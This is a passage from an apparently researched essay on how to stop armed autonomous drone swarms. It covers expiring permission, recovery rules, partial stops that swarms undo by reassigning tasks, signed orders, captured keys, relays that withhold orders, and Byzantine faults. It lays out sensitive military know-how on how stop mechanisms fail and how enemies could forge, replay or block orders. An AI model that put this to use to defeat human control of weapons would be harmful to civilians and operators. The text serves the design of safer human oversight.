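A rate of 1 per cent would be well within the treaty's 10 per cent limit. Even if the batteries in those mines had run down as intended, clearance teams would have to treat each one as a live explosive. Most states have joined a complete ban on anti-personnel mines, including those that self-destruct.

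In September 2022 a drifting mine exploded against a Romanian minesweeper that had gone to destroy it in the Black Sea. The mine would not have exploded if it had become harmless when it began to drift, as the 1907 rule requires. A timer or safety switch therefore needs testing after rough handling, bad weather and long storage, as well as in the laboratory.

### Restoring permission when the link returns

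A drone that has lost its permission may regain contact a few seconds later. If one heartbeat restores full permission, a poor link can make the drone alternate between attacking and holding fire. With a 60-second limit and nine in ten heartbeats missing, it would on average have permission for about two minutes, then lose it for about 50 seconds. At any moment, about 28 of the hundred drones would be without permission.

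In a 2026 article for West Point's Modern War Institute, the researcher Burak Oktenli calls this "permission flapping" and proposes that weapons should "contract immediately, but recover deliberately". Engineers use a similar principle, hysteresis, to keep machines from switching back and forth around a threshold. A thermostat, for example, may turn the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21.

Oktenli's proposal covers any evidence on which permission depends, including navigation and target recognition as well as the radio link. It has four parts:

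1. Before fielding, designers specify what must be true for each kind of action, from navigating to attacking.
2. A failed condition removes the permission at once, but recovery requires good evidence over a longer period, independent confirmation, new input from an operator, or a combination of these.
3. The restored permission applies only to the evidence that justified it. If the target track or the software version changes before the attack, the drone has to qualify again.
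4. Testers try to make the weapon recover too early, for instance by interrupting its signals in short pulses.

The length of the recovery period matters as much as the original time limit. If a drone must receive six heartbeats in a row before it may attack again, recovery takes about 36 seconds on average over a link that delivers 95 per cent of them. It takes more than ten minutes if half are lost, and will practically never happen if nine in ten are lost. A long recovery is reasonable when the permission is to attack near civilians, but may be too slow for a defensive system facing a mass attack. Oktenli argues that the recovery rule should vary by weapon and mission.

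One possible objection is that an enemy could create a safe zone by jamming continuously. Oktenli replies that a weapon that loses permission to attack can still navigate, track targets, relay data or return. It could also remain free to attack some kinds of target if several independent onboard sensors agree. This only partly answers the objection, because the enemy is still safe from attack by a drone that can only track, and allowing attacks based on onboard sensors brings back some of the risk that expiring authority removes. The proposal is also a design argument, with no trial results to support it.

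In a swarm, a lapse caused by silence should end when the drone meets the recovery conditions, but a stop order should remain in force until someone with authority lifts it. Otherwise, a drone returning from behind the ridge could receive a heartbeat meant for another task before it received the stop order, and resume its attack. When it regains contact, the drone should first request the latest orders from the operator or its neighbours.

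The drone should also treat its old target as invalid until it has checked the current assignments. While it was out of contact, another drone may have taken over the task, or the operator may have learned that the target was a civilian bus.

When a jammer shuts down or a transmitter restarts, a hundred drones may meet the recovery conditions within seconds. An operator cannot check a hundred targets at once. It would be safer to restore permission to one squad at a time, starting with drones that have reported their position, target and remaining battery life, while the others continue to hold their fire.

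## Stopping only part of a swarm

A swarm that regains its permission one squad at a time is partly stopped for a while. An operator may also want to stop only part of a swarm from the start, because the rest is doing something useful. Unlike a total stop, which covers every unit and function, a partial stop covers only some units, areas, tasks or functions.

Partial stops can fail because designers build swarms to survive losses. If the software treats a stopped drone like a destroyed one, it will give that drone's work to another drone.

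### Four kinds of partial stop

| Stop by | Example | Better than a total stop when | How it can misfire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Drones 12, 40 and 77 hold their fire | A few drones have a fault that the others don't share | Other drones take over their tasks |
| Area | No attacks within 2 kilometres of a village | The danger is confined to one place | A target drives out of the area, or a drone miscalculates its position |
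| Task | No drone attacks a particular convoy | The drones work properly but the target was a mistake | A drone finds the convoy again and lists it as a new target |
| Function | Attack off, but navigation, radio and collision avoidance on | All the drones may share a fault in target recognition | The drones keep passing targets to weapons outside the swarm |

A total stop can put friendly troops in danger. Suppose 80 of 100 drones are hunting vehicles while the other 20 protect a column of troops by intercepting enemy drones. If the operator stops all 100 because the hunters have misidentified a bus, the column loses its protection, possibly in the middle of an attack. Stopping only the hunt for vehicles avoids this. But a partial stop depends on a correct diagnosis. If the operator doesn't know why the hunters misidentified the bus, and the interceptors run the same recognition software,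 it may be safer for all 100 to hold their fire.

An operator who stops a swarm by function can leave collision avoidance on. Horaira (2026), in *Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures with ACO Pheromone Claims*, simulated drones that take up positions in a shape such as a star. All 720 runs without the collision-avoidance filter ended in collisions, and the same runs with the filter had none. The filter is separate from the software that assigns positions and needs only the locations of nearby drones, so an operator could switch off position assignment and leave the filter on.

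Even with the filter, a few collisions occurred in other runs, mostly in traffic jams among 150 or more drones. An order that leaves thirty drones circling over one village could also cause a traffic jam, unless they fly at different heights.

### How an auction reassigns a stopped drone's targets

The standard method for sharing out tasks without a central planner is the consensus-based bundle algorithm, which Choi, Brunet and How (2009) presented in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation*. A bundle is the list of tasks that one drone plans to carry out. The algorithm has five steps:

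1. Each drone scores every open task by how well it fits into the drone's planned route, for example by how little distance it adds.
2. The drone adds the task with the best score to its bundle, provided that the score beats the highest bid it knows of. It repeats this until the bundle is full or no suitable task remains.
3. The drone sends its neighbours a table showing the highest bid for each task and which drone made it.
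4. If another drone has outbid it on a task, the drone drops that task and every task it added afterwards, because their scores assumed that it would carry out the dropped one.
5. The drones repeat these steps until their tables agree.

*Consensus Based Task Allocation for Angles-Only Local Catalog Maintenance of Satellite Systems* (2026) explains that drones' plans often overlap at first because they don't communicate while building their bundles. The drones then remove the overlaps by exchanging tables. Choi and colleagues proved that, under reasonable assumptions about the scores, the drones always reach an assignment in which no two have the same task. They also described a simpler version with one task per drone, which suits a single-use explosive weapon.

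Suppose drones A, B and C are 200, 500 and 900 metres from a lorry, and each bids 1,000 minus its distance. Their bids are 800, 500 and 100, so A wins the lorry. If the operator stops A and its bid disappears, the lorry passes to B, the next-highest bidder. If the operator then stops B, the lorry passes to C.

How soon this happens depends on whether A releases its claim to the lorry when it stops. If it does, the others can bid at once. If A just stops transmitting, its claim may stay in the other drones' tables until it expires.

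In the basic form of the algorithm that Horaira tested, claims never expired, so a destroyed drone's claim could block its position for good. That would also protect a stopped drone's target, because other drones could not claim it. But under the worst conditions, with half of all messages lost, only 5 per cent of runs formed the shape. A version with expiring claims succeeded in 99 per cent after tuning. Designers therefore have a strong reason to let claims expire, even though this also lets other drones bid for a stopped drone's targets.

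A stopped drone could instead circle without firing and keep renewing its claim to the lorry. This would keep other drones away for a while, but it would fail if the drone lost contact, ran out of power or a closer drone outbid it.

### Thirty drones over a village

Suppose a swarm of 100 single-use armed drones is attacking vehicles across a wide area. Thirty are over a village, each targeting a different vehicle there. Another 50 have targets elsewhere, and 20 have no target. The operator learns that the vehicles in the village belong to people at a market and orders the thirty to hold their fire and circle. All thirty obey within a second.

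Their software returns the 30 vehicles to the pool of open tasks, because a drone that is holding its fire cannot attack them. The 20 drones without targets then claim 20 of the vehicles. If those drones are 2 kilometres away and fly at 20 metres per second, they arrive 100 seconds later. The other 10 vehicles stay in the pool until more drones become available.

Every drone has followed its orders, and the operator's display correctly shows that all thirty have stopped. To protect the village, the operator has to cancel the task as well as stop the drones.

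| Order | What the other 70 drones do | Remaining danger to the market-goers |
|---|---|---|
| The thirty hold their fire | Twenty claim vehicles in the village | Up to 20 attacks, and up to 10 more later |
| The thirty hold their fire, and all 100 drop the thirty vehicles as targets | They ignore those entries in the task list | A drone may detect one of the vehicles again and list it as new |
| As above, with no attacks within 2 kilometres of the village | They ignore every vehicle in that area | A vehicle may leave the area |
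| All 100 hold their fire | They stop attacking everywhere | None from drones that obey the order |

The order to withdraw the vehicles has to reach all 100 drones. If each drone receives a single broadcast with probability 0.95, an average of 3.5 of the 70 still active will miss it, and any of those could still claim a vehicle. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* (Lott and Honary, 2026) describes a similar problem, in which several robots may visit the same target if they miss the message that one of them has already been there. Each drone should therefore store and forward a withdrawal as it would a stop order.

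Closing the area helps only while the vehicles remain inside it. A lorry driving from the village at 50 kilometres per hour covers 2 kilometres in under two and a half minutes. The circling drones could track the vehicles on camera and report their positions, so that other drones recognise them once they leave the area.

### Withdrawing a task for good

Withdrawing a task has to prevent every drone from taking it. Many auction systems already have a release message, but it only gives up one drone's claim. Lott and Honary's version cannot erase a stronger claim by another drone. In Horaira's system, a drone that gives up a position leaves a marker that keeps old copies of its claim from returning, but other drones may still take the position.

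One way is to let the operator enter a bid no drone can beat. The operator then wins the thirty vehicles and assigns nobody to attack them. But this bid must not expire like an ordinary one. In Horaira's system, at ten updates per second, a claim becomes invalid about 13 seconds after its owner last renewed it.

Closing an area can cause a problem later if the swarm gives priority to neglected places. In *Reliability- and Connectivity-Constrained Age-of-Information Optimization for UAV Swarm IoT Data Collection* (2026), four simulated drones collected data from groups of ground sensors, and the researchers removed one drone halfway through. The priority of the groups it had served rose as they went without service, until the other three drones began serving them. A swarm with the same rule could send many drones to the village as soon as the operator reopened the area, so the software should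 hold the area's priority constant during the stop.

Designers could also require new permission before another drone takes over a task. *HearthNet* (2026) describes this approach for software agents that run a smart home. When an agent fails, the system reissues its unfinished task only if another agent can do it and is newly authorised under the current rules. Otherwise, the system tries again later or refers the task to a person.

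In a swarm, requiring the operator to approve each takeover would prevent other drones from automatically taking over the attack on the village vehicles. But if the enemy shot down thirty drones, the operator might have to approve thirty takeovers during the battle. A reasonable compromise would be to let drones take over search areas automatically but require approval before they take over an attack.

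### What self-repair experiments imply

Experiments on failures show how quickly a swarm might replace units stopped on purpose. In *Market-Based Replanning for Safety-Critical UAV Swarms in Search and Rescue Missions*, Giacomossi, Haglund and colleagues (2026) simulated eight small drones searching for a person in 64 squares. When one drone failed, the others took over its squares after an average of 13.1 seconds. With two failures, the average was 17.7 seconds, and the swarm found the person in 93 per cent of trials, compared with 99 per cent without failures.

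Horaira removed half of a swarm of 34 drones without notifying the rest. In 96 per cent of runs, the remaining drones refilled at least 90 per cent of the most important positions. The median time was 186 updates, or about 19 seconds at ten updates per second. A tuned version of the bundle algorithm needed about 13 seconds. With three-quarters of the drones removed, the first method still succeeded in 71 per cent of runs and the bundle algorithm in 88 per cent.

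An operator who stops half a swarm without withdrawing that half's tasks may therefore interrupt the mission for only a few seconds. The exact times are a poor guide to combat, because both studies simulated short distances, and Giacomossi and colleagues expect real radio links to slow the handover of tasks. But a drone can take over a target on its list long before it arrives there, so the operator should withdraw the tasks in the same message that stops the drones.

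Swarms can repair their communication links too. Varadharajan, Adams and Beltrame (2019), in *Failure-Tolerant Connectivity Maintenance for Robot Swarms*, simulated 40 and 80 robots that formed relay chains from a base to four distant targets. The researchers made some relays fail by removing their ability to communicate. The robots could still reach the targets when each relay had a 70 per cent chance of failing, but the median time rose from about two minutes without failures to about three and a half. A relay ordered to stop and switch off its radio would look the same to its neighbours as one of these failures.

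Varadharajan, St-Onge and colleagues (2019), in *Swarm Relays*, tested the repair of longer gaps. Their simulated chains had about six relays on average, and the researchers disabled up to five in a row. The robots treated a link as broken after five seconds, and those on either side of the gap then moved towards each other until they regained contact. Each additional disabled relay lengthened recovery by about 5 per cent. The team also built chains with real wheeled and flying robots, but reported no repairs with them.

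This kind of repair could undermine an area stop. If a relay drone lands in the village and goes silent, neighbouring drones may fly towards the village to close the gap. The operator should instead switch off the relay's weapon and leave it flying with its radio on, or tell the swarm to end the chain.

The system in *Failure-Tolerant Connectivity Maintenance for Robot Swarms* already has an order for ending a chain of robots. If there are too few robots to reach every target, the robot at the base broadcasts a "dismantle" message to the chain with the fewest robots. This message withdraws the chain's task as well as its robots, which move back towards the base. The robot at the far end reports when it has returned.

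Under the published rules, a relay robot checks for a missing neighbour before it checks for a dismantle order. It could therefore try to repair a chain that the other robots are taking down. A deliberate stop should take precedence over every repair rule. The experiments measured only how chains form and recover from failures, so they did not test this.

### Leaders, votes and relays

Stopping a leader can put another unit in charge, as happened when leaders failed in experiments by Zhu and colleagues. The trade magazine European Security & Defence describes such succession as a normal feature of drone swarms. A leader that circles with its radio on may continue to assign targets to its followers. The operator therefore has to specify whether the leader should stop attacking, stop assigning targets, or both.

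An operator could also separate the units before stopping them. Zhu and colleagues also showed that their robots can split into independent groups, each with its own leader. An operator could split off the thirty drones over the village and then stop that group. But these groups can also merge when they meet, so a stopped group would have to stay separate until someone lifted the order. The other group would still need to remove the stopped drones from its task list.

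Partial stops can also distort votes. Suppose at least three of five drones must vote for an attack before any of them may attack. If the operator stops three, the remaining two can never approve an attack, which is safe. But if breaking off an attack or returning to base also requires three votes, the two drones cannot do that either.

Some systems avoid such deadlocks by reducing the number of votes required. In Giacomossi and colleagues' design, three drones inspect a possible sighting of the missing person, and all three must confirm it. If one fails, the software removes it from the vote, so a single working drone may decide alone. Suppose each drone wrongly confirms a sighting one time in ten, independently of the others. All three would then be wrong together once in 1,000 sightings. If a swarm used this rule to approve attacks, stopping two of the three drones would make a wrong approval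 a hundred times as likely at these rates.

If the software counts a stopped drone as healthy, the vote may never finish. Giacomossi and colleagues had set no time limit, and some votes stalled because a working drone was stuck and couldn't reach its position. Designers should decide in advance how to count a stopped drone. It should count as a vote against approving an attack, but it should not be able to block a decision to break one off.

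Stopping relay drones can split the network. If two relays over a ridge connect 25 drones to the operator, landing both will cut those 25 off from later orders, including a withdrawal of the village vehicles. Relays should therefore forward their orders first and land last, as in a total stop.

Researchers are also developing ways for separated groups to reconnect. *Zero-Shot Scalable Resilience in UAV Swarms* (2026) assumes that the surviving drones share a reference point and know the last positions of those they lost. Reconnecting lets the operator reach the 25 drones again, but their task lists may still contain the village vehicles. The drones should update those lists before doing anything else, as they should after any lost link.

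### When the sensor, the planner and the weapon are different machines

In the earlier example of a networked force, the sensor is a camera drone, the planner is software in a command vehicle and the weapon is a distant battery. Suppose the rocket launcher they are about to attack turns out to be a lorry carrying pipes.

| What the operator stops | What it prevents | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
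| The sensor | New reports from that camera | The planner uses the old report or another sensor |
| The planner | New assignments from that software | The battery carries out an assignment it already has |
| The weapon | Further fire from that battery | The planner assigns the lorry to another weapon |

Stopping the weapon is the most direct way to prevent an imminent shot, but it protects the lorry only from that battery. Stopping the planner affects many weapons at once, but doesn't cancel the assignments it has already made. Stopping the sensor is usually the weakest choice and can make matters worse, because the camera may be the only way to see that the target is a lorry or that people have gathered around it. It would be better to stop the camera from nominating targets but keep its video on.

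As in the village, the operator also needs to withdraw the target. All three machines, and any that could replace them, have to mark the lorry as prohibited. They also need a common way of identifying it, since the camera drone may record it as track 17 and the battery only as a set of coordinates.

Defences against drones already combine equipment from different manufacturers. According to European Security & Defence, Drone Dome, made by the Israeli company Rafael, uses radar from another firm, RADA, along with radio receivers, cameras, jammers and a laser. Stopping the software that coordinates such a defence could expose everyone it protects. If the software has misidentified one aircraft, cancelling that target is much safer than shutting down the whole defence.

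The machines in a networked force may also have different commanders. The camera drone could belong to a reconnaissance company, the planning software to a brigade headquarters and the battery to an allied army. If each commander can stop only the machines under their own command, nobody can withdraw the lorry as a target across the whole network.

The lowest-ranking commander above all three, or an officer acting on that commander's behalf, needs authority over them. A coalition may have no single commander with that authority, so the countries would have to agree on a shared procedure before the operation. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not settle the matter, since it may not cover the unarmed camera drone.

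The common commander could take longer to respond than it takes to fire the rockets. It would therefore make sense to let any of the three commanders withdraw a target across the whole network at once, but to let only the common commander restore it. A mistaken withdrawal, however, could protect a real rocket launcher while it fires on friendly troops. The common commander would need to review each withdrawal quickly, while the camera is still watching the target.

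## False orders, jamming and faulty units

If any of three commanders can withdraw a target, an enemy who imitates one of them can protect a real rocket launcher. Stop orders have the same weakness, and a swarm that anyone can stop is useless in war. But if the drones reject every outside signal, their owner may be unable to stop them either. They therefore have to reject unauthorized orders and still obey a genuine one that arrives late, through a relay that may be faulty.

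### How a drone recognises a genuine order

A digital signature is a number that the operator's computer calculates from a message and a private key. Each drone carries a matching public key, which it can use to check signatures but not to create them. If someone changes "hold fire" to "attack" along the way, the check fails. A drone can therefore accept a signed order from any relay.

Signing messages takes time on small computers. *TBRD* (2025) describes a way to authenticate Remote ID, the broadcasts in which drones announce their identity and position, that cut signing time from 1.2 seconds to 10 milliseconds. In the convoy example, an extra 1.2 seconds would have raised the number of strikes from four to five. A control station can sign faster by using a faster computer. The TBRD method delays checking instead, because the sender reveals the key for each message only after sending it.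 A drone could hold its fire while it waits for the key, but then anyone could make it pause by sending a fake order.

A valid signature doesn't prove that an order is new. According to *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles* (2025), a drone without sequence numbers or another freshness check can't distinguish a new command from a recording of an old one. The order numbers that keep delayed copies from overriding newer orders also block such recordings, as long as the signature covers the order number and the swarm and mission identifiers.

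Signatures don't help against jamming, which can still make the drones' permission lapse.

### What one captured drone exposes

Some drones will come down in enemy territory, so designers should assume that the enemy will examine one. If all hundred drones in a swarm share one secret key for creating and checking orders, an enemy who captures one can command the other 99. With public-key signatures, the captured drone contains only the key for checking orders.

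A captured drone also contains the key it uses to sign its reports, so the enemy could forge a report that the drone has stopped. The operator should cancel that key once the drone is missing. Each drone should also sign its own report, so that a captured leader can't falsely report that its followers have stopped.

Some designs make stored keys less useful to someone who captures a drone. *BAZAM* (2024) bases drones' keys partly on tiny manufacturing differences between chips, so copying a drone's memory isn't enough to recover its keys. In *Securing Cross-Domain Internet of Drones* (2025), drones agree on new keys for each session, and an attacker who obtains their current long-term keys can't use them to recover the keys of earlier sessions.

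A captured drone may also hold records of the mission. In *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy* (Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo, 2023), every robot had a copy of the swarm's shared message log. An investigator can reconstruct the whole mission from one surviving robot, but so could an enemy unless the log is encrypted and the key is stored elsewhere.

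### Relays that withhold orders

A compromised relay can't forge a signed stop order, but it can fail to pass one on. If every route from the operator to a drone runs through compromised relays, nothing can guarantee delivery.

Separate routes reduce this risk. A drone that can check an order's signature needs only one honest route, so three separate routes are enough to withstand two dishonest relays. Without signatures, the drone has to accept whatever most routes deliver, so it needs five. Suppose one relay in ten is dishonest, independently of the others, and each route has five relays. The chance that every relay on a single route is honest is then 59 per cent. With three separate routes, the chance that at least one is fully honest is 93 per cent.

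When every route from the operator to a unit passes through a compromised relay, a stop order may never arrive. The harm is limited if the unit's permission to act expires unless the operator keeps renewing it with regular messages, called heartbeats. A relay that can't forge orders can't forge heartbeats either, so the permission still lapses after the operator stops sending them.

During a partial stop, heartbeats continue for the rest of the swarm, so a compromised relay could forward them while withholding the order that protects the village. Each heartbeat should therefore include the number of the latest stop order, covered by the same signature. A drone that has missed an order can then detect this, hold its fire and request the order.

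### The Byzantine generals

A drone with damaged memory or hostile software may send one neighbour an order to attack and another an order to stop. Engineers call such units Byzantine, after a story about an army whose generals include traitors. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) uses the story to study how the loyal generals can agree on a plan. It assumes that every message arrives but the sender may be lying, whereas in the Two Generals problem messages may get lost.

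The method has to meet two conditions. All loyal generals must follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the commander's order. Without signatures, three units can't do this if one of them is faulty. Suppose a leader commands drones A and B:

1. The leader tells A to attack, but B tells A that the leader's order was to stop.
2. Either B is lying, or the leader gave them different orders. A can't tell which.
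3. If B is lying, A has to obey the leader and attack. A must therefore also attack if the leader is the faulty one, because both cases look the same to A.
4. By the same reasoning, if the faulty leader told B to stop, B has to stop. Two healthy drones then do opposite things.

Lamport and colleagues extended the result to larger groups. If 3m units could tolerate m faulty ones, three units could each simulate a third of the group and solve the three-unit problem, which has no solution. A group therefore needs at least 3m + 1 units to tolerate m faulty ones, so a hundred drones can tolerate at most 33 faulty ones. Agreeing on even an approximate time for an action requires just as many units.

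Four units can tolerate one traitor if each of the three followers sends the other two the order it received and then acts on the majority version. This takes nine messages. In a swarm of a hundred where every drone takes part and messages each of the others separately, the same method needs 9,801 messages to tolerate one faulty drone and about 950,000 to tolerate two.

Signatures remove the three-to-one requirement. A and B can show each other the leader's signed orders, one to attack and one to stop, which proves that the leader is faulty. If both treat conflicting orders as "hold fire", they will both stop. This works with any number of faulty units, as long as the healthy ones can reach one another through healthy relays.

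Most of what a drone does when it stops requires no agreement with other drones, so the three-to-one limit does not apply.

| Part of stopping | Needs agreement? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Obeying a signed stop order | No | Each drone can check the signature itself |
| Letting permission lapse | No | Each drone has its own timer |
| Reporting an end state | No | The operator counts the signed reports |
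| Deciding without an operator that the swarm is malfunctioning | Yes | Observations differ, and faulty drones may lie |
| Expelling a suspect drone | Yes | One faulty drone could otherwise expel healthy ones |
| Sharing out the remaining tasks | Yes | Two drones could take the same task |

### Experiments with faulty robots

Strobel and colleagues tested how well a swarm can agree when some members send false data. They had 24 small wheeled robots estimate how much of a chequered floor was white. The true figure was 25 per cent, but up to nine of the robots always reported zero.

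Each robot paid digital tokens to submit an estimate and earned tokens if the estimate was close to the group's. Robots that kept sending false readings ran out of tokens and lost influence. With nine faulty robots, the median error stayed below 2.2 percentage points. With a quarter of the swarm faulty, it stayed below 2.1 points, compared with more than 6.5 when the researchers simply combined all the readings. In simulations of up to 120 robots, it stayed below 3 points.

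Nine out of 24 is more than a third, which is consistent with the result of Lamport and colleagues because the robots signed their messages and the faulty ones only sent false readings. Agreement took longer with more faulty robots, and typical runs lasted about 15 minutes. A swarm might use such a method to judge whether its sensors are reliable, but the method is far too slow for calling off a dive.

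Hostile robots can defeat the token system by keeping their false reports just close enough to the group's average to be accepted. Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) simulated this attack in *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO*, and it pulled the group's estimate down. The researchers then let the robots vote by submitting lists of suspects, and any robot named on at least half of the lists was expelled. The hostile robots voted against the healthy robots whose readings were closest to the average.

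In one test, hostile robots kept joining a healthy swarm of 12, with two more arriving after each expulsion. When newcomers could vote after one valid estimate, the hostile share reached 100 per cent in some periods and remained high. When they needed ten, it peaked at 80 per cent but fell below 33 per cent in the last 15 minutes, when no more hostile robots joined. Healthy robots also expelled one another by mistake, partly because the white tiles were clustered and honest readings differed.

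A swarm's vote to expel a unit works like a stop order against it, so hostile units can use the vote to stop healthy ones. A military swarm can fix its membership before launch, which keeps newcomers out, but a drone that an enemy takes over in flight would already have a vote. A safer design would have the vote alert the operator and make the suspect drone hold its fire until the operator decides.

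Zero-trust security similarly doesn't treat a message as reliable just because it comes from inside the network. TII's *A Zero-Trust Approach to Autonomic Swarm Security, Resilience, and Safety* proposes that drones authenticate every contact, check one another's observations and discount data from a faulty drone before the error spreads. A "mother" drone could also take over an erratic "daughter" to keep it from crashing into a crowd. However, an enemy who captured the mother could take over healthy daughters too, so the only control a mother should have over its daughters' weapons is the ability to make them hold fire.

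TII also discusses "apoptotic" computing, which would give machines a pre-programmed death like that of diseased cells. Expiring authority is a milder version, since the machine loses only its permission to attack.

### False stops and missed stops

A false stop happens when a swarm stops in response to a signal its owner did not send, and a missed stop happens when it fails to respond to a genuine stop signal. Making drones harder to stop with fake signals can make missed stops more likely, so designers have to weigh the two harms.

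Let F be the harm from a false stop, M the harm from a missed stop and p the probability that a signal is genuine. Obeying the signal has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, and ignoring it has an expected cost of pM. Obeying is better when

p > F / (F + M).

Suppose a swarm is hunting vehicles near a market, and ignoring a genuine stop signal would be 20 times as harmful as obeying a false one. The drones should then stop even if the signal is only 5 per cent likely to be genuine. For interceptors protecting a column of troops, obeying a false signal might be four times as harmful as ignoring a genuine one. They should then stop only if the signal is more than 80 per cent likely to be genuine.

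The harm from a false stop also depends on the state it leaves the units in. A doubtful signal should therefore trigger only a mild, reversible stop, and an order to self-destruct should require much stronger proof.

If a missed stop would do more harm than a false one, it makes sense to make stopping easy and restarting hard. For example, any one of five control stations could stop the swarm, but restarting it would take three. *Information-Theoretic Threshold Designated-Verifier Digital Signatures for Resource-Constrained Devices* (2026) describes a type of digital signature that controllers can create only when a set number of them take part. Its example is a search-and-rescue mission in which several controllers sign the drones' instructions.

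Suppose each of the five stations has a 10 per cent chance of being out of contact, independently of the others. At least one will be available to stop the swarm 99.999 per cent of the time, and at least three will be available to restart it 99.1 per cent of the time. If an enemy has a 1 per cent chance of stealing each station's key, again independently, its chance of getting the three keys needed to restart the swarm is about 1 in 100,000.

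But the same enemy would have a 4.9 per cent chance of being able to stop it. An obvious objection to making a swarm easy to stop is that enemies would then try to trigger stops. If they could do so every ten minutes and each restart took five minutes, the swarm would be out of action half the time. They could also send so many false signals that few were genuine, and the drones would then do better to ignore them.

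This is a good argument against letting drones stop on unsigned signals, but a weaker one against letting a single station stop them. If the stations can reach one another, restarting can require several approvals without being slow, and the other stations can cancel the stolen key after the first false stop. The objection is strongest for defensive swarms, where even a short interruption can lead to deaths, so their designers could reasonably require two stations to agree before the interceptors stop.

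### Whether to keep a link at all

Signed orders are useful only if the drone has a receiver. Some experts argue for weapons that work without communications, because transmissions can reveal a unit's position, bandwidth is scarce and an enemy can jam or exploit the link. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* calls the continuous link to a human operator the critical weakness of today's uncrewed systems. The US research agency DARPA planned for very low bandwidth in CODE, a programme for drones that collaborate under jamming. Its developers were to count on no more than 50 kilobits per second back to a human commander, according to Scharre in C4ISRNET's *To understand autonomous weapons think about electronic warfare* (2018).

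Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote Directive 3000.09, argues in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that people can exercise judgement before launch. In one example, a commander authorises an attack in an area without communications, and an operator launches an air-to-air missile that finds its own target. Nobody can overrule the missile after launch, as is already the case with some missiles in service. Horowitz expects autonomy to work best on "cleaner" battlefields, and thinks an autonomous tank would probably need much more human oversight.

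The missile example is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's principle that people must be able to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that misbehave. The directive's limits on time and area would not help if the missile targeted the wrong aircraft within those limits.

Schwencke (2026) takes the opposite side in *For the U.S., the autonomous battlefield must have a tether*, describing the preference for keeping a human "on the loop", able to supervise and intervene, as more than normative. Recent deaths show what is at stake. In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) reports that ten drones whose targets AI had identified killed at least two combatants near Bakhmut two years earlier, and that autonomous weapons killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026.

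A link to an operator does not guarantee control, however. Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* argues that an operator who approves a machine's targets within seconds is not exercising judgement. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) likewise warns that supervision turns into rubber-stamping under time pressure. It also warns that targeting software can be confidently wrong in unfamiliar conditions, and that enemies will exploit reliance on autonomy. Without the link, therefore, enemies can still exploit the system, and the operator loses the chance to correct a mistake.

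The two sides often have different links in mind. Approving every target may require live video, while a signed stop order could fit into about 100 bytes. Over a link of 50 kilobits per second, that takes 16 milliseconds to send. A heartbeat of the same size every five seconds would use about 0.3 per cent of the capacity. A drone that only receives gives off no deliberate radio signal, although the operator's transmitter does, but the operator can't confirm that the drone has stopped.

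Even such a low-bandwidth link can be jammed, and the two sides would still disagree about what a drone should do when it receives no signal. The answer should depend on how long the weapon flies and how many civilians are near its targets. A receiver adds little to a weapon that strikes within seconds of release, like the munitions in Work's example. But saving bandwidth is a poor reason to omit the receiver from a drone that circles for an hour above roads full of civilian traffic.

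## How swarms flown so far are stopped

One of the best-documented swarm flights took place on 27 August 2015, when researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School, a US Navy university in California, had 50 small fixed-wing drones in the air at once. Each drone had three separate radio links. *Live-Fly, Large-Scale Field Experimentation for Large Numbers of Fixed-Wing UAVs* (Chung, Clement and colleagues, 2016) describes the aircraft, the software and the radio traffic. Public accounts of armed swarms are much less detailed, and many come from the companies that make the drones.

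### Fifty drones over Camp Roberts

Each drone weighed 2.5 kilograms, cruised at 18 metres per second and could fly for about 50 minutes. It carried a camera but no weapon. The team had flown 30 drones at once five weeks earlier, according to the U.S. Navy's *ARSENL Reaches Its Ultimate Goal of 50 Autonomous UAVs in Flight* (2015).

The swarm flew as two groups of 25, side by side. Within each group, every drone had its own height, 15 metres from the next, so the whole group could circle without collisions. One person gave orders to the groups and another monitored the health of the aircraft. A group order worked in three steps:

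1. The operator broadcast one message over a Wi-Fi network that all the drones shared.
2. The drones worked out their individual roles. To fly in formation, for example, each drone identified the highest aircraft in its group and followed it.
3. A second computer on each drone passed waypoints to the autopilot, which flew the aircraft.

The drones broadcast their positions ten times a second and their health twice a second. Each drone used these reports to keep its own picture of the swarm, so two drones could have different pictures and choose different leaders.

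The operator could order drones to land one at a time or as a group. Each drone's software also checked that a group behaviour was safe to start, then watched for faults such as two conflicting behaviours running at once. If it detected an unsafe state, it switched off all group behaviour and sent the drone to a safe circling point. The autopilot kept running, so the drone could leave the group without losing control of its flight.

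This fallback handles software faults inside one drone. It would not react if 25 healthy drones correctly followed their leader to the wrong place. It also ran on the same computer as the group behaviours, so if that computer froze, both could fail.

The other two radios could bypass that computer. One connected a ground station directly to a single drone's autopilot, and the other let a pilot fly a single drone by hand. The team reserved both for debugging and emergencies.

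### Lost messages and a faulty drone

Each drone sent out its position ten times a second, and Chung and colleagues recorded how many of these reports every other drone received. With all the drones on the ground, each generally received between six and ten reports per second from each of the others. After 15 had taken off, the drones in the air still received reports from one another, and so did those on the ground, but reception between the two groups was poor. After 25 had taken off, almost no reports got through between air and ground.

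The drones raised their transmitting power tenfold on take-off, yet reception was slightly worse in the air than on the ground. When all 50 were flying, the drones in each group of 25 received signals from their own group better than from the other. Chung and colleagues think distance was the likely cause. A stop order relayed from drone to drone would therefore have spread more easily within a group than between the two.

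Repetition could make up for much of this loss. If each drone received a given message with probability 0.6, the low end of the range on the ground, a single broadcast would reach about 30 of the 50 drones. Ten broadcasts in one second would reach all 50 about 99.5 per cent of the time, if the losses were independent. But the measurements cover reports between drones. Chung and colleagues don't report how many drones received each order from the ground station or how quickly they obeyed, and they describe no test of a stop order.

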